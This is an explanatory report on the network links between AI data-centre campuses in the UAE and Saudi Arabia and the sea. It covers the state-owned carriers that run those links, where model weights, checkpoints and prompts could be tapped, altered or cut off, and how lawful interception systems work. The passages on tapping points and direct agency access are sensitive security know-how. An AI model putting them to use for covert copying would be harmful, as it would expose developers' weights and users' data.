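# State-owned telecom carriers and lawful interception at Gulf AI campuses

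## The campuses, the data that leaves them and who might listen

An AI campus is a group of data centres that share power supplies and a private network and hold the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building several, largely for American technology companies. Optical fibre connects each campus to its users and operators. In both countries, the state controls the carriers, the companies licensed to run public telecom networks. Carriers must also be able to copy traffic for the authorities, a duty called lawful interception.

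The arrangement matters because the campuses will hold the weights of trained AI models, the long lists of numbers that make up each model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The same fibre will also carry the questions that companies, ministries and private individuals put to the models. How much of this a carrier, the state that owns it or an intruder could see or disrupt depends on the details of each link, and developers and carriers have published little about those. Part of the answer therefore has to be inferred from how carriers usually connect data centres of this size.

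### The sites and their state in December 2026

The most advanced project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two governments unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres on ten square miles, with the computing power reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The host state therefore has a presence inside the campus as well as on the fibre network outside it.

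The first tenant is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. According to the official launch notice, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 builds it through its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Cisco supplies network equipment and security. It is less clear who owns the processors. The research group Epoch AI, in its directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, thinks G42 probably owns them and OpenAI uses them.

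*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the first phase, two buildings for 200 megawatts, was complete. A year earlier, the head of the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala had expected it to be finished in the third quarter (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). Completed buildings still have to be brought into operation, and Epoch AI put operating capacity at zero in mid-November, though its newest satellite image was a year old by then. It projected that both buildings would be running in December, with computing power equal to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the full gigawatt would follow around January 2028. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a figure of 500 megawatts in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the other sources, because even adding the 100-megawatt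 centre that the same developer is about to deliver in the emirate of Ajman brings the total to only 300.

The campus may also be split up. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and Emirati officials then began to reconsider putting 5 gigawatts in one place. Four of the people who spoke to Reuters, all anonymously, said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. G42 told the agency that work was progressing as planned. If the anonymous accounts are right, the carriers' fibre will matter more, because data that would have stayed on one campus will have to travel between distant sites.

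Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched in May 2025. PIF now holds 51% and the oil company Saudi Aramco 49%, after a deal reported at the start of November in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Humain is aiming for 3 gigawatts by 2030 but has described far less as running. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reported that the company's AI cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation in September 2026, with 35.1 planned by 2027, and that the Saudi Ministry of Commerce was already using it for inspections and fraud detection.

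Most of the rest is under construction, out to tender or on paper:

- At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- In Riyadh, Humain was seeking a builder in October for a 100-megawatt centre with an option to double it, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported.
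- A contractor has won the infrastructure work for a 6-gigawatt Humain campus, the subject of MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). That is twice Humain's whole target for 2030, so most of it must lie further off.

The foreign customers matter more here than the megawatts because they would bring valuable model weights into the kingdom. In November 2025 HUMAIN (2025) announced a site of more than 500 megawatts with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to train future versions of xAI's Grok models and to serve users. Musk put the first phase at 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Under the same HUMAIN announcement, AWS would run up to 150,000 Nvidia processors in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that a further 50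 megawatts should go to an unnamed American customer in June 2027, subject to final agreements. For now, then, questions about large stores of frontier weights mainly concern Abu Dhabi.

### What crosses the campus boundary

Operators do not publish a list of what passes in and out, but the purpose of the sites settles most of it.

Model weights are the most sensitive data that crosses the campus boundary, with the possible exception of checkpoints. The launch notice for Stargate UAE promises "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers from finished models, and a model that OpenAI trained elsewhere has to reach Abu Dhabi over a network or on physical drives. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, about as much as a laptop's drive holds. The transfers are rare, perhaps one for each new version and site, but each one contains the whole model.

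A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, usually with the extra data needed to resume the run after a failure, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. Someone who stole one would get a model that may not be public yet and could train it further. Checkpoints leave a campus when a developer backs them up elsewhere or moves a run. This risk is more relevant to the xAI site in Saudi Arabia, where Humain has announced training, than to Stargate UAE, whose launch notice focuses on serving users.

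When a developer trains one model at two sites at once, each site trains on different data, and the two must synchronise by repeatedly merging the results. In the simplest method, the sites exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every step. Newer methods let each site train alone for longer and then send less. A single update is of little use to a thief, but someone with a starting copy of the model, a recording of every update and knowledge of the training recipe could rebuild the finished weights. It is unknown whether anyone will train this way in the Gulf, though a dispersed Emirati campus would make it more attractive.

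Training data enters the campuses in bulk, and it varies in sensitivity more than anything else on the list. Text from the public web is of little use to a spy, while hospital records or a company's source code may be very useful. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the launch that the platform would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to the models, so some of the incoming data will be state records, used either for training or to answer questions.

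Users send prompts and receive answers all day. Each exchange is small, often a few kilobytes, and the harm from reading one falls on the person or organisation that wrote the prompt. The total volume could be enormous, and much of it could be foreign. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects the campus to serve people within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half of the world's population by its count. A question from Mumbai would then reach the UAE campus through an Emirati carrier's network, or at least through its buildings.

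Remote administration is easy to overlook because it involves so little data. Engineers in other countries log in to install software, change settings and replace keys. The commands are of little interest in themselves, but an attacker who captures an administrator's credentials can instruct the machines to send the weights out. This traffic should get nearly as much protection as the weights.

Finally, logs record who used what, when, and what failed. Most are moderately sensitive, since they show which customers are active and how busy the cluster is. Logs that include full prompts are as sensitive as the prompts themselves. In the UAE, G42 is piloting a diplomatic use of such records, called the "Common Operating Picture". The UAE Embassy describes it as a live view of the workloads on American-made AI chips in the country, which lets American partners check who is using the chips. The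 main worry with this system is forgery, because a false record could hide the misuse that the system is meant to reveal.

All of this is far less than the traffic between processors. In one rack of the Nvidia GB300 type chosen for Stargate UAE, 72 processors can exchange about 130 terabytes per second. That is roughly a thousand terabits per second, compared with a few hundred for the newest undersea cables. The processors constantly pass pieces of calculations to one another at this rate, over copper and short fibres inside the building, so a carrier neither handles nor sees this traffic. Anyone intercepting it would need to be in the building or control the machines.

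### What each layer of a network shows

Networks wrap data in layers, each inside the one below, and what an observer can see depends on which layers are open. To send the question from Mumbai, the user's device and a machine in Abu Dhabi first agree on secret keys and open an encrypted session, normally with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The device then splits the encrypted text into packets and labels each with the sender's and recipient's internet addresses. At each hop, the sending equipment puts the packet in a frame, which carries it over a single link to the next piece of equipment. A laser turns the frames into pulses of light.

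The lowest layer is light in a glass fibre. One fibre can carry dozens of colours at once, each a separate channel of hundreds of gigabits per second. Anyone who copies the light also copies everything in the layers above, but needs suitable receivers to turn it back into data. Without decoding, the light reveals little beyond which channels are in use. It does not show how much data they are carrying, because the lasers keep transmitting when there is nothing to send.

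Someone monitoring a link can see the hardware addresses of the two devices on it and the length and timing of each frame. On a line that serves one customer, the addresses reveal little because they are always the same, but the frame lengths and timing show how much the customer is sending and when.

A carrier that routes internet traffic can learn more from packets, because its routers must read each packet's destination address to forward it. Public registers list which organisation holds which block of addresses. The carrier can therefore tell, without reading the contents, that a customer in one city exchanged forty kilobytes with a particular AI company's machine at 10.14. If the campus leases only a wavelength of light or a bare fibre, the carrier does not need to look at packets, although it could still copy them.

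An encrypted session hides the text, but its opening messages often still show the name of the service the user is contacting, unless both sides support a newer extension that conceals it. The size and timing of the exchange remain visible throughout. Encryption at a lower layer hides more, including the addresses inside, but only until the data reaches the device that decrypts it. The data is readable again at the endpoints, the machines at either end of the encrypted connection, so an observer who controls one can read it without tapping the fibre.

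### Who might listen, and what they could do

The host state, acting through its carrier, is best placed to listen. It doesn't need to break in, it can watch many lines for years, and it can require the carrier's staff to help and keep quiet. The constraints on it are mostly political, since both countries' plans depend on American chips and customers, and an AI company that caught its host copying weights could leave.

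A third state that has broken into the carrier gains some of the same access. It sees what passes through the systems it has reached, but it has to get its copies out of the carrier's network unnoticed. That is easy with a list of who contacted whom and much harder with terabytes of model weights. The third state also has less to lose in the Gulf than the host does.

A technician, a construction crew or a foreign intelligence service with physical access to a cable could tap it without legal authority or a password. They could clip a device onto a fibre in a manhole or in the building where an undersea cable comes ashore. They would see only the traffic on that cable, and they would lack the carrier's records of which channel belongs to whom.

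These observers could do harm by reading traffic, inferring information from its patterns, altering it or cutting it off. Encryption is a strong defence against reading, but it does not stop an observer from cutting the connection.

| Observer | Reading | Learning from the pattern | Altering | Cutting off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state through its carrier | Anything unencrypted on any line the carrier runs | On all those lines, for years | At the carrier's own equipment | By order |
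| Third state inside the carrier | Anything unencrypted that passes the systems it controls | The same, plus the carrier's stored records | Possible, with a risk of discovery | Until the carrier repairs the damage |
| Someone at the cable | Anything unencrypted on that cable | On that cable | Hard, because equipment has to go into the line itself | Easy, with a cutting tool |

An observer can record encrypted traffic today and hope to decrypt it later, with stolen keys or better computers. Stolen model weights lose much of their value during the wait, since newer models overtake them within a year or two, but a minister's prompts may stay sensitive for decades. An observer can also learn from the pattern of traffic immediately, without any keys. For example, a terabyte-sized burst into the campus shortly before a product launch is a fair sign that a new model has arrived.

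Altering traffic is hard when the endpoints encrypt properly, because they detect and reject changed packets. The danger comes before that protection is in place, such as when a machine looks up an address or verifies a key. An attacker who succeeds at that stage can pose as the other endpoint and read everything that follows.

Cutting off a campus would disrupt it without stealing any data, and a hostile state has already shown that it is willing to cause disruption. AWS's services in the region were still affected in September by the March strikes, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target, The Straits Times reported. A severed cable would do less damage than an attack on buildings and be quicker to repair, but users abroad would lose the service and the operators' engineers could lose remote access. The monitoring feed to American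 partners would also stop unless it had another route out, while the processors inside would keep running.

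## The state-owned carriers and the route from campus to undersea cable

The carriers that matter most to the Gulf campuses are e& (formerly Etisalat) and du in the UAE, and stc in Saudi Arabia. All three are publicly traded, but a government fund holds more than half of each.

### Who controls the carriers

The Emirates Investment Authority, the UAE federal government's investment fund, owns 60% of e& and appoints seven of its eleven directors, according to e&'s *Corporate Governance Report 2025*. The other shareholders elect the remaining four. Special resolutions need three quarters of the shares represented at a meeting, so in theory the other shareholders can block one, but only if more than half of their shares are represented. If half are absent, the state's 60% is three quarters of the shares represented.

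The same fund holds 50.12% of du, as Reddy reported in the newspaper Aletihad. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state investor, held another 10.06% through a subsidiary until September 2025, when it sold three quarters of that stake to the public. Varghese's *du raises Dh3.15 billion in secondary share sale on 'strong investor appetite'* reports that the sale raised 3.15 billion dirhams, about $860 million. Mubadala kept 2.52%, as MEA Tech Watch's *Du Shareholder Mamoura Offers 7.5% Stake in Telecom Operator* had projected. More of du's shares now trade freely, but the federal fund can still outvote all the other shareholders combined.

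Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns 62% of stc, according to EnterpriseAM. PIF also owns a majority of Humain, so the kingdom's main AI developer and its largest carrier have the same controlling shareholder.

State ownership of a carrier matters more when a demand for interception stretches or exceeds the law, since private carriers in many countries must also comply with lawful demands. A private carrier may go to court or leak the story, but managers who owe their jobs to the state have much less reason to do either. Owning shares does not in itself give the owner a copy of the carrier's traffic, because directors approve budgets and appoint executives but do not operate the network.

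The UAE government also takes a large part of the carriers' profits before shareholders receive any. In July 2026 the finance ministry extended the federal royalty on e& and du for 2027 to 2029, as Aletihad's *UAE extends federal royalty regime for e& and du until 2029* (2026) reported. The royalty is 38% of each company's net profit in the UAE, and a 9% corporate tax applies to the rest. Together the two charges take about 43.6% of that profit. The federal fund owns 60% of what remains at e&, which brings the state's total share of e&'s domestic profit to about 77%. At du the total is about 72%. The ministry also set a minimum combined annual payment of 5.7 billion dirhams ($1.55 billion) for e& and 1.8 billion ($490 million) for du. du's *Extension of Federal Royalty Scheme for the Period 2027–2029* (2026) confirms the terms for du.

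This gives the government a financial reason to keep the carriers' foreign customers happy, though not a strong one. Most of the profit comes from ordinary phone and broadband customers, so losing one campus contract would probably make little difference to it.

The Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), the UAE's regulator, renewed both Emirati carriers' licences for 20 years from 9 August 2026. e& (2026) told investors that its own would run until 8 August 2046. MEA Tech Watch's *UAE renews e& and du telecom licences through 2046* reports that the new licences require both companies to spread their international connections over several land systems and undersea cables, and to reduce the number of single points of failure. They must also keep backup capacity and regularly test their disaster recovery plans. e& had already checked the backup arrangements of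 more than 830 network nodes in a regulator's drill in 2025.

These duties make a campus less likely to lose its connection. They do little to limit surveillance, because a carrier that runs both cables could still monitor the traffic, even if the cables lie in separate trenches to protect against accidental cuts.

### Why a campus cannot simply go around them

A private fibre network across the UAE would cost very little compared with a gigawatt of processors, so the main obstacle is legal. The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications* (2003), as since amended, bars anyone from operating a public telecom network or providing telecom services to subscribers without a licence or an exemption. Only a company whose creation the authorities have approved for the purpose can hold a licence, and an applicant cannot appeal against a refusal. Anyone who breaks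 this rule risks up to two years in prison, a fine of 50,000 to 1 million dirhams, or both. An AI company could easily afford the maximum fine, about $272,000, but the risk of prison would worry its local managers.

The law's broad definition of a telecom service includes local and international leased circuits. Khazna, the builder of Stargate UAE, would therefore need a licence or an exemption to lay a cable to the coast and rent capacity on it to its tenants.

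The law makes a narrower allowance for private networks. It defines a private network as one that operates strictly for the benefit of "a certain entity or group of entities under a single ownership", to serve their own needs. A link that a cloud company built between two of its own data centres for its own traffic would seem to qualify. Stargate UAE is a harder fit because G42, Oracle and OpenAI do not have the same owner. Each could perhaps have its own private network, but one network shared by all three looks more like a public service. The authorities write the regulations that set the detailed conditions, so they have a good deal of discretion.

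Even a company that qualifies would run into practical limits:

- **Land.** Licensed public carriers may lay cables across most public land free of charge. A private network's owner does not get this right and would have to negotiate for its route.
- **Equipment.** Nobody may connect telecom equipment to a network without the regulator's permission. Government bodies are exempt, but the law's definition of a government body leaves out commercial companies, even those that the state owns, so G42 could not use the exemption.
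- **The coast.** A private network inside the UAE still has to join an undersea cable or a foreign land network to reach users abroad, and in practice that means dealing with e& or du.

Radio doesn't solve the problem either. Anyone who sets up a transmitting station needs a frequency licence from the same regulator, and a satellite link has far less capacity than a fibre. The most realistic way around the carriers is to carry encrypted drives by aeroplane, which works for moving model weights but not for answering millions of users.

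Saudi Arabia applies the same basic rule. Under its Telecommunications and Information Technology Act of 2022, a company needs permission from the Communications, Space and Technology Commission to offer telecom services to the public. The kingdom differs mainly in having more suppliers. A campus there could buy from stc's rivals, such as Mobily and Zain, or use fibre that runs along the Saudi Electricity Company's power lines. This choice gives a campus some bargaining power and some protection against failures at stc, but less independence from governments than it may seem to, because the Saudi state controls the electricity company and e& is the largest shareholder in Mobily, with about 28%. To lay its own long-distance fibre, a campus owner would probably still need the commission's consent and rights over the land.

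### When the carrier is also a partner

In both countries, the carrier and the campus landlord do business together, and in some cases the same people help run both, so a tenant has less reason to expect them to monitor each other.

Until March 2025, e& owned 40% of Khazna Data Centers. It sold the stake for $2.2 billion, and Khazna announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, and Silver Lake, an American investment firm, had become minority shareholders. G42 holds the majority. In the same announcement, Khazna described e& as a continuing partner that would help deliver "AI-grade connectivity". This is the clearest public sign that e& connects Khazna's sites, although the announcement does not name any campus.

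Personal ties remained after the sale. e&'s chairman, Jassem Alzaabi, sits on MGX's board and on Abu Dhabi's council for artificial intelligence. Another e& director, Mansoor Almansoori, chairs Core42, G42's cloud company. e& classifies him as an independent director, and he also chairs its audit committee. Shared directors are common among state companies in a small country and are not evidence that anyone passes on customers' data. But they make it less likely that either G42 or e& would object loudly if the other misused its access.

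In July 2026 e& and Core42 began selling AI computing together. Core42 rents out the processors, and e& supplies dedicated links to them from customers' offices (e&, 2026). Customers, mainly UAE companies and government bodies that want to keep their data in the country, can order the service from their e& account manager. The announcement does not mention Stargate UAE. The carrier now resells AI computing to these customers as well as owning the line, so it will know who is renting processors and how they connect, even if it cannot read what they send.

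e& is building up its own cloud business too. According to e&'s *Integrated Annual Report 2025*, it was preparing to launch a sovereign cloud on technology from Oracle, one of the operators of Stargate UAE. It was also working with AWS and with the Chinese company Huawei on AI. Huawei's presence does not give it access to the campus, but an American tenant would want to know which supplier's equipment e& uses on the tenant's own links.

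The Saudi plan would give the carrier a direct role in the campus. In December 2025 stc and Humain signed a six-month memorandum to set up a joint data-centre company, of which Humain would own 51% and stc 49%. stc group said its subsidiary center3, which runs data centres and undersea cable systems, would be its partner in the venture. The plan was for up to 1 gigawatt, starting with 250 megawatts, and anything further would depend on customers signing contracts.

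The partners had not yet formed a company when the memorandum expired in June 2026, so they extended it for six months from the 18th, according to MEA Tech Watch's *stc and HUMAIN Extend Talks on AI Data Center Joint Venture* (2026). Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain, stc extend MoU for Saudi AI data center venture* (2026) reported that they still had regulatory, operational and commercial conditions to meet. Neither partner appears to have announced a finished company since the extension, which runs out in mid-December.

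If the venture goes ahead, PIF will control both partners and indirectly hold about 56% of the joint company (51% of Humain's 51%, plus 62% of stc's 49%). The same corporate group could then part-own a foreign tenant's building, supply its land fibre and operate the undersea cable's landing station. Some of these links don't depend on the venture, since stc also mentioned in its announcement that center3 already works on Humain's connectivity, though it gave no details.

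### From the campus to the sea

Suppose a developer wants to send a five-terabyte checkpoint from Abu Dhabi to a data centre in India. On a 400-gigabit-per-second link, the transfer would take less than two minutes. Khazna and the carriers do not appear to have published a map of the campus's links, so most of what follows describes normal industry practice. The example uses a real landing station, which du operates at Kalba on the UAE's east coast.

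The checkpoint leaves the storage machines and passes through a border router, usually the last device under the control of the tenant or its operator. A short fibre connects this router to the meet-me room, a locked room where the landlord lets tenants and carriers connect their cables. At Stargate UAE, Khazna would normally own the room and the panels on its walls, while each carrier would own the equipment in its own rack or cage. The landlord's technicians, the carriers' engineers and maintenance contractors all have ordinary reasons to enter. Large sites usually have two such rooms, far apart, so that one fire cannot cut every connection.

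From the meet-me room, the light travels through underground ducts to one of the carrier's exchanges in the city. The carrier owns the ducts, fibre and exchange. If the customer has rented one wavelength, equipment at the exchange may combine it with other customers' channels on a single fibre. The carrier's staff and contractors can enter the exchange, and the manholes along the street are harder to guard. UAE law requires anyone whose digging would interfere with a carrier's cables to notify the carrier and the regulator, then wait for a carrier representative to arrive. This offers some protection against accidents, but presumably not against a crew trying to reach the fibre secretly.

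The long-haul leg crosses the country from Abu Dhabi, on the Gulf, to Kalba, about 200 kilometres away on the Gulf of Oman, outside the Strait of Hormuz. Light in a fibre fades with distance, so carriers place amplifiers typically every 80 to 100 kilometres. An amplifier strengthens all the colours at once without decoding any of them. It often stands in a small, unstaffed building that the carrier owns and its maintenance crews visit occasionally.

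At the cable landing station, the land fibre meets the undersea cable. On a traditional system, terminal equipment converts the signal into a form that can cross thousands of kilometres of seabed, and other equipment sends electric current down the cable to power the undersea amplifiers. du owns the Kalba station, but the terminals inside may belong to a cable company, a foreign carrier or a cloud provider. Their engineers and the equipment makers' technicians would need access, normally with du's permission and under its rules. More traffic from different customers comes together at the landing station than in any other building on the route.

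The cable leaves the station through a short underground section and a manhole near the beach before it enters the sea. The undersea section to India may belong to a single company or a group of carriers. Traffic on this section doesn't pass through any building unless the cable has a branch to another country and the traffic goes ashore there. In Mumbai, the traffic passes through a second landing station and a second land network, both under Indian law.

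The steps in Saudi Arabia are similar, but the distances are longer. Riyadh is about 400 kilometres from the Gulf coast and 850 from Jeddah on the Red Sea, so its traffic passes through several more amplifier sites. The coastal campus at Oxagon could have a very short land route if a suitable cable comes ashore nearby.

### Landing parties and private fibre pairs

An undersea cable usually has a landing party in each country, a licensed company responsible for bringing it ashore. The landing party obtains the permits, provides or arranges the landing station, looks after the equipment on land and connects the cable to the country's networks. Carriers that build a cable together often each act as the landing party in their own country, but a private company that builds one has to find a local partner.

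du has taken on this role for two new systems. One is the Singapore-India-Gulf cable, known as SING, which the Cyprus-based company Datawave is developing. du (2026) is an investor in that cable as well as its landing partner in Kalba. The other is Fibre in the Gulf (FIG), a project of the Qatari carrier Ooredoo, which will also come ashore at a du station, according to Sharma (2026), in *Ooredoo, du Expand Regional Connectivity With FIG Subsea Cable and AI Infrastructure*. In both cases a foreign company leads the project, but an Emirati state-controlled carrier owns the building through which its data enters the UAE.

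Cloud companies increasingly buy whole fibre pairs in such cables, with one fibre for each direction, instead of renting capacity from a carrier. FIG will have 24 pairs and a total capacity of up to 720 terabits per second, so each pair could carry about 30 terabits per second. A one-terabyte model could be sent in roughly a quarter of a second at that rate.

The owner of a fibre pair normally installs its own terminal equipment at both ends. It decides how to encrypt the signal and when to upgrade, and no other customer's data travels on the pair. On many newer cables, the owner can also place its terminals in an inland data centre and have the landing station only connect one fibre to the next. The landing party's staff then have no terminal to manage for that pair and would have to tap the fibre itself to copy the signal.

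The landing party still owns the station and often supplies the power for the whole cable, including the private fibre pairs. The owner of a private pair also needs a land link between the station and the campus, which in the UAE would most likely come from e& or du. Cloud companies can therefore own their connection from one coast to another and still depend on a state-controlled carrier for the last 200 kilometres.

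### What the carriers sell

A campus can buy that land link in several forms, which differ mainly in how much of the equipment the carrier runs. e& sells a range for AI sites under the name AI-Net:

| Type of link | What the customer rents | Who runs the optical equipment | e&'s product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet transit | Delivery of packets to any address on the internet | The carrier, which also runs the routers | AI Connect |
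| Wavelength service | A channel of fixed capacity on a shared fibre | The carrier | AI Turbo Connect |
| Managed fibre | Fibre reserved for one customer | The carrier | AI Opti Connect |
| Dark fibre | Fibre with no equipment attached | The customer | None in the brochure |

AI Connect is e&'s internet access service with more direct routes to large cloud and AI providers, plus guarantees on delay and availability. The company offers it to small businesses as well as companies that train models. A campus would need something like it to reach the public, because users can be on any network in the world.

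A wavelength is more suitable for large transfers between known places. AI Turbo Connect offers 100 or 400 gigabits per second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in 80 or 20 seconds respectively. Customers can choose an unprotected, protected or "diversified" link. In the industry, these terms usually mean no backup, an automatic switch to a spare path, and two physically separate routes. e& intends the service for large cloud companies that connect AI data centres, among others.

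AI Opti Connect is the most interesting of the three for Stargate UAE. It gives the customer its own long-distance fibre, but e& supplies the optical equipment and monitors the link from end to end. Service agreements last three to five years, and e& suggests the product for cloud companies that want to link Abu Dhabi, Dubai and the northern emirates. Fibre would have to run between the same places if the UAE spread its campus over several sites, as officials have reportedly considered.

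The industry calls this arrangement a managed optical fibre network. Carriers developed it largely for countries where cloud companies would prefer to run their own fibre but cannot get a licence or find fibre to lease. The UAE's rules make it a natural market for such networks.

The e& brochure does not list dark fibre, but this is weak evidence that e& refuses to lease it. Customers of this size negotiate their own contracts, and the allowance for private networks seems to let a company light a leased fibre for its own traffic. Still, a customer that wants the carrier's equipment off its line probably has to ask for a special arrangement. The choice between dark fibre and a line lit by the carrier affects how much the carrier can observe and what the customer has to encrypt itself.

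### The cables and land routes

Cables that start inside the Gulf pass through the Strait of Hormuz to reach the open ocean, and most cables to Europe then go through the Red Sea and across Egypt. More than 90% of data traffic between Europe and Asia takes the Egyptian route, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies research cited in *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race* (Hancock, 2026). Existing systems such as AAE-1 and SEA-ME-WE 5 follow this route and land at Fujairah on the UAE's east coast and on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast.

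Houthi attacks have largely stopped new cable construction in the Red Sea since 2024, and both Meta and Google have delayed projects there. The war with Iran has made work inside the Gulf difficult as well. Carriers have responded with a series of alternatives, most of which are not finished:

| System | Route | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Africa | Around Africa, with landings on the Red Sea and an extension into the Gulf | A group led by Meta that includes center3 | Most of the African ring is complete; delays in the Red Sea |
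| SING | Kalba, Muscat, Mumbai, Chennai, Kedah in Malaysia, Singapore | Datawave, with du as an investor | Planned |
| FIG | From Oman through the Gulf states to Iraq, then over land through Turkey to Europe | Ooredoo | Due in late 2027; cable ships could not enter the Gulf in August 2026 |
| SONIC | 1,931 kilometres over land from Jeddah through Riyadh to Oman | stc and Ooredoo | Due around February 2027 |
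| SilkLink | 4,500 kilometres of fibre across Syria to the Mediterranean | stc | First phase expected between August 2027 and February 2028 |
| WorldLink | By sea from the UAE to Iraq, then over land to Turkey | A private Iraqi and Emirati group | In phases over about five years |

The Omani carrier Omantel and du designed a shorter project, the Oman Emirates Gateway, to link du's data hub in Dubai with a data centre at Barka on the Omani coast, where traffic can move on to other international cables. Like SING's landing in Kalba, it gives the UAE a route to the Indian Ocean that doesn't depend on a long cable from deep inside the Gulf.

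FIG shows how hard it is to avoid every weak point. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, told Hancock that FIG would be the first cable between Asia and Europe to bypass both the Suez Canal and the Bab-el-Mandeb strait at the mouth of the Red Sea. But its route runs through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war had closed to Ooredoo's cable ships when Fakhroo spoke in August. Meanwhile, the company was building the land sections and surveying other parts of the seabed, but some of its work in Iraq was on hold.

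The land routes also involve more governments. Data sent by undersea cable from Kalba to Mumbai can go directly from an Emirati station to an Indian one. Data sent to Europe through Iraq and Turkey would cross two more countries, each with its own carriers, amplifier sites and security services. SilkLink would likewise carry traffic through Syria. These routes are clearly an improvement for customers worried mainly about outages, but they also add places where someone could copy the traffic.

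The Gulf carriers remain part of the route in all of the new systems. stc is building or taking part in several of them, and du provides the UAE landing for two. WorldLink is privately owned, but it would still need a licensed connection to the UAE's network.

### What the companies have not disclosed

None of the partners named at the launch of Stargate UAE is an Emirati carrier. Khazna has said that its partnership with e& continues, which makes e& the most likely supplier of at least some links. It is unclear from the public announcements whether du supplies others, how many separate routes leave the campus, where they reach the sea, or whether the links are wavelengths, managed fibre or dark fibre. Neither OpenAI nor Oracle is known to own a fibre pair that lands in the UAE.

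The campus will probably use both e& and du, over at least two routes to the east coast, with managed fibre or wavelengths for bulk transfers and ordinary internet connections for users. This is a guess based on the products on sale and on the fact that operators of large data centres rarely rely on one carrier when they can have two, and a private contract for dark fibre would change it.

Even less is public about the Saudi sites. center3 already works with Humain on connectivity, which makes stc the obvious candidate in Riyadh, but the announcements give no details of which buildings center3 connects or how. The carriers for the planned xAI site and for Oxagon are also unclear. AWS normally connects its data centres through a worldwide network that it manages itself, and would probably want to extend it to its AI Zone in Riyadh, but it would still have to obtain fibre inside the kingdom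 from another provider.

The most useful missing fact about any of these campuses is who owns and operates the optical equipment at the campus end of each link. If the tenant owns it, the carrier may receive only a signal that the tenant has already encrypted. If the carrier owns it, as in e&'s managed product, the carrier's engineers handle the signal from the meet-me room onwards, so the tenant has to encrypt its data before it reaches that room.

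## How lawful interception works and what UAE and Saudi law require

Carriers usually have to prepare for interception in advance, because a network without the right equipment cannot start copying traffic on the day an order arrives. Manufacturers therefore build the copying function into routers, mobile gateways and other network machines. The carrier adds a separate system that receives orders, switches on the copying and delivers the copied traffic.

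Most lawful interception systems follow standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and 3GPP, the consortium behind the 4G and 5G standards. ETSI wrote the basic design in the 1990s, and 3GPP has adapted it for mobile networks. The carriers e&, du and stc have not published how their systems work, but they buy equipment from the same few manufacturers as carriers elsewhere, so the design is probably similar.

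### From the order to the agency's screen

Suppose investigators want to monitor the office broadband line of a trading company in Dubai. Under the standard design, the process has six steps:

1. The agency sends the carrier an order, on paper or electronically. The order identifies the line, for example by its internet address, and has start and end dates. It also specifies whether the agency may have the content or only the metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and for how long.
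2. A small team of cleared staff at the carrier checks the order and enters it into the administration function, the control software of the interception system. The software gives the order a reference number and sets the line as a target in the right network equipment.
3. The equipment, in this case probably a router, compares passing traffic with the target's address and copies whatever matches. The original continues to its destination without a noticeable delay.
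4. The copies go to a mediation function, which converts them into the standard format, adds the reference number and the time, and leaves out anything the order does not cover.
5. The mediation function sends the results to the agency's monitoring centre, where software reassembles the packets into calls, web sessions or files.
6. When the order expires, the administration function removes the target from the equipment.

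The handover interface between carrier and agency has three channels, which the standards label HI1, HI2 and HI3. HI1 carries the order and messages about its status, HI2 carries the metadata, and HI3 carries the content. Because the channels are separate, the carrier can send metadata without content to an agency that has permission only for metadata.

The design hides the copying from the target and from most of the carrier's staff. An engineer who checks the router's settings should not be able to see which lines it is copying. This secrecy protects investigations but also makes misuse hard to notice, which is one reason intruders have attacked these systems.

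### When the agency connects itself

In the process above, a carrier employee sees every order and can question one that names the wrong line or has expired. Some states bypass the employee by giving the agency direct access. The agency then either operates the administration function from its own terminal or receives a permanent copy of the traffic and picks out what it wants on its own premises. The carrier pays for and maintains the equipment but does not learn whose traffic the agency is reading.

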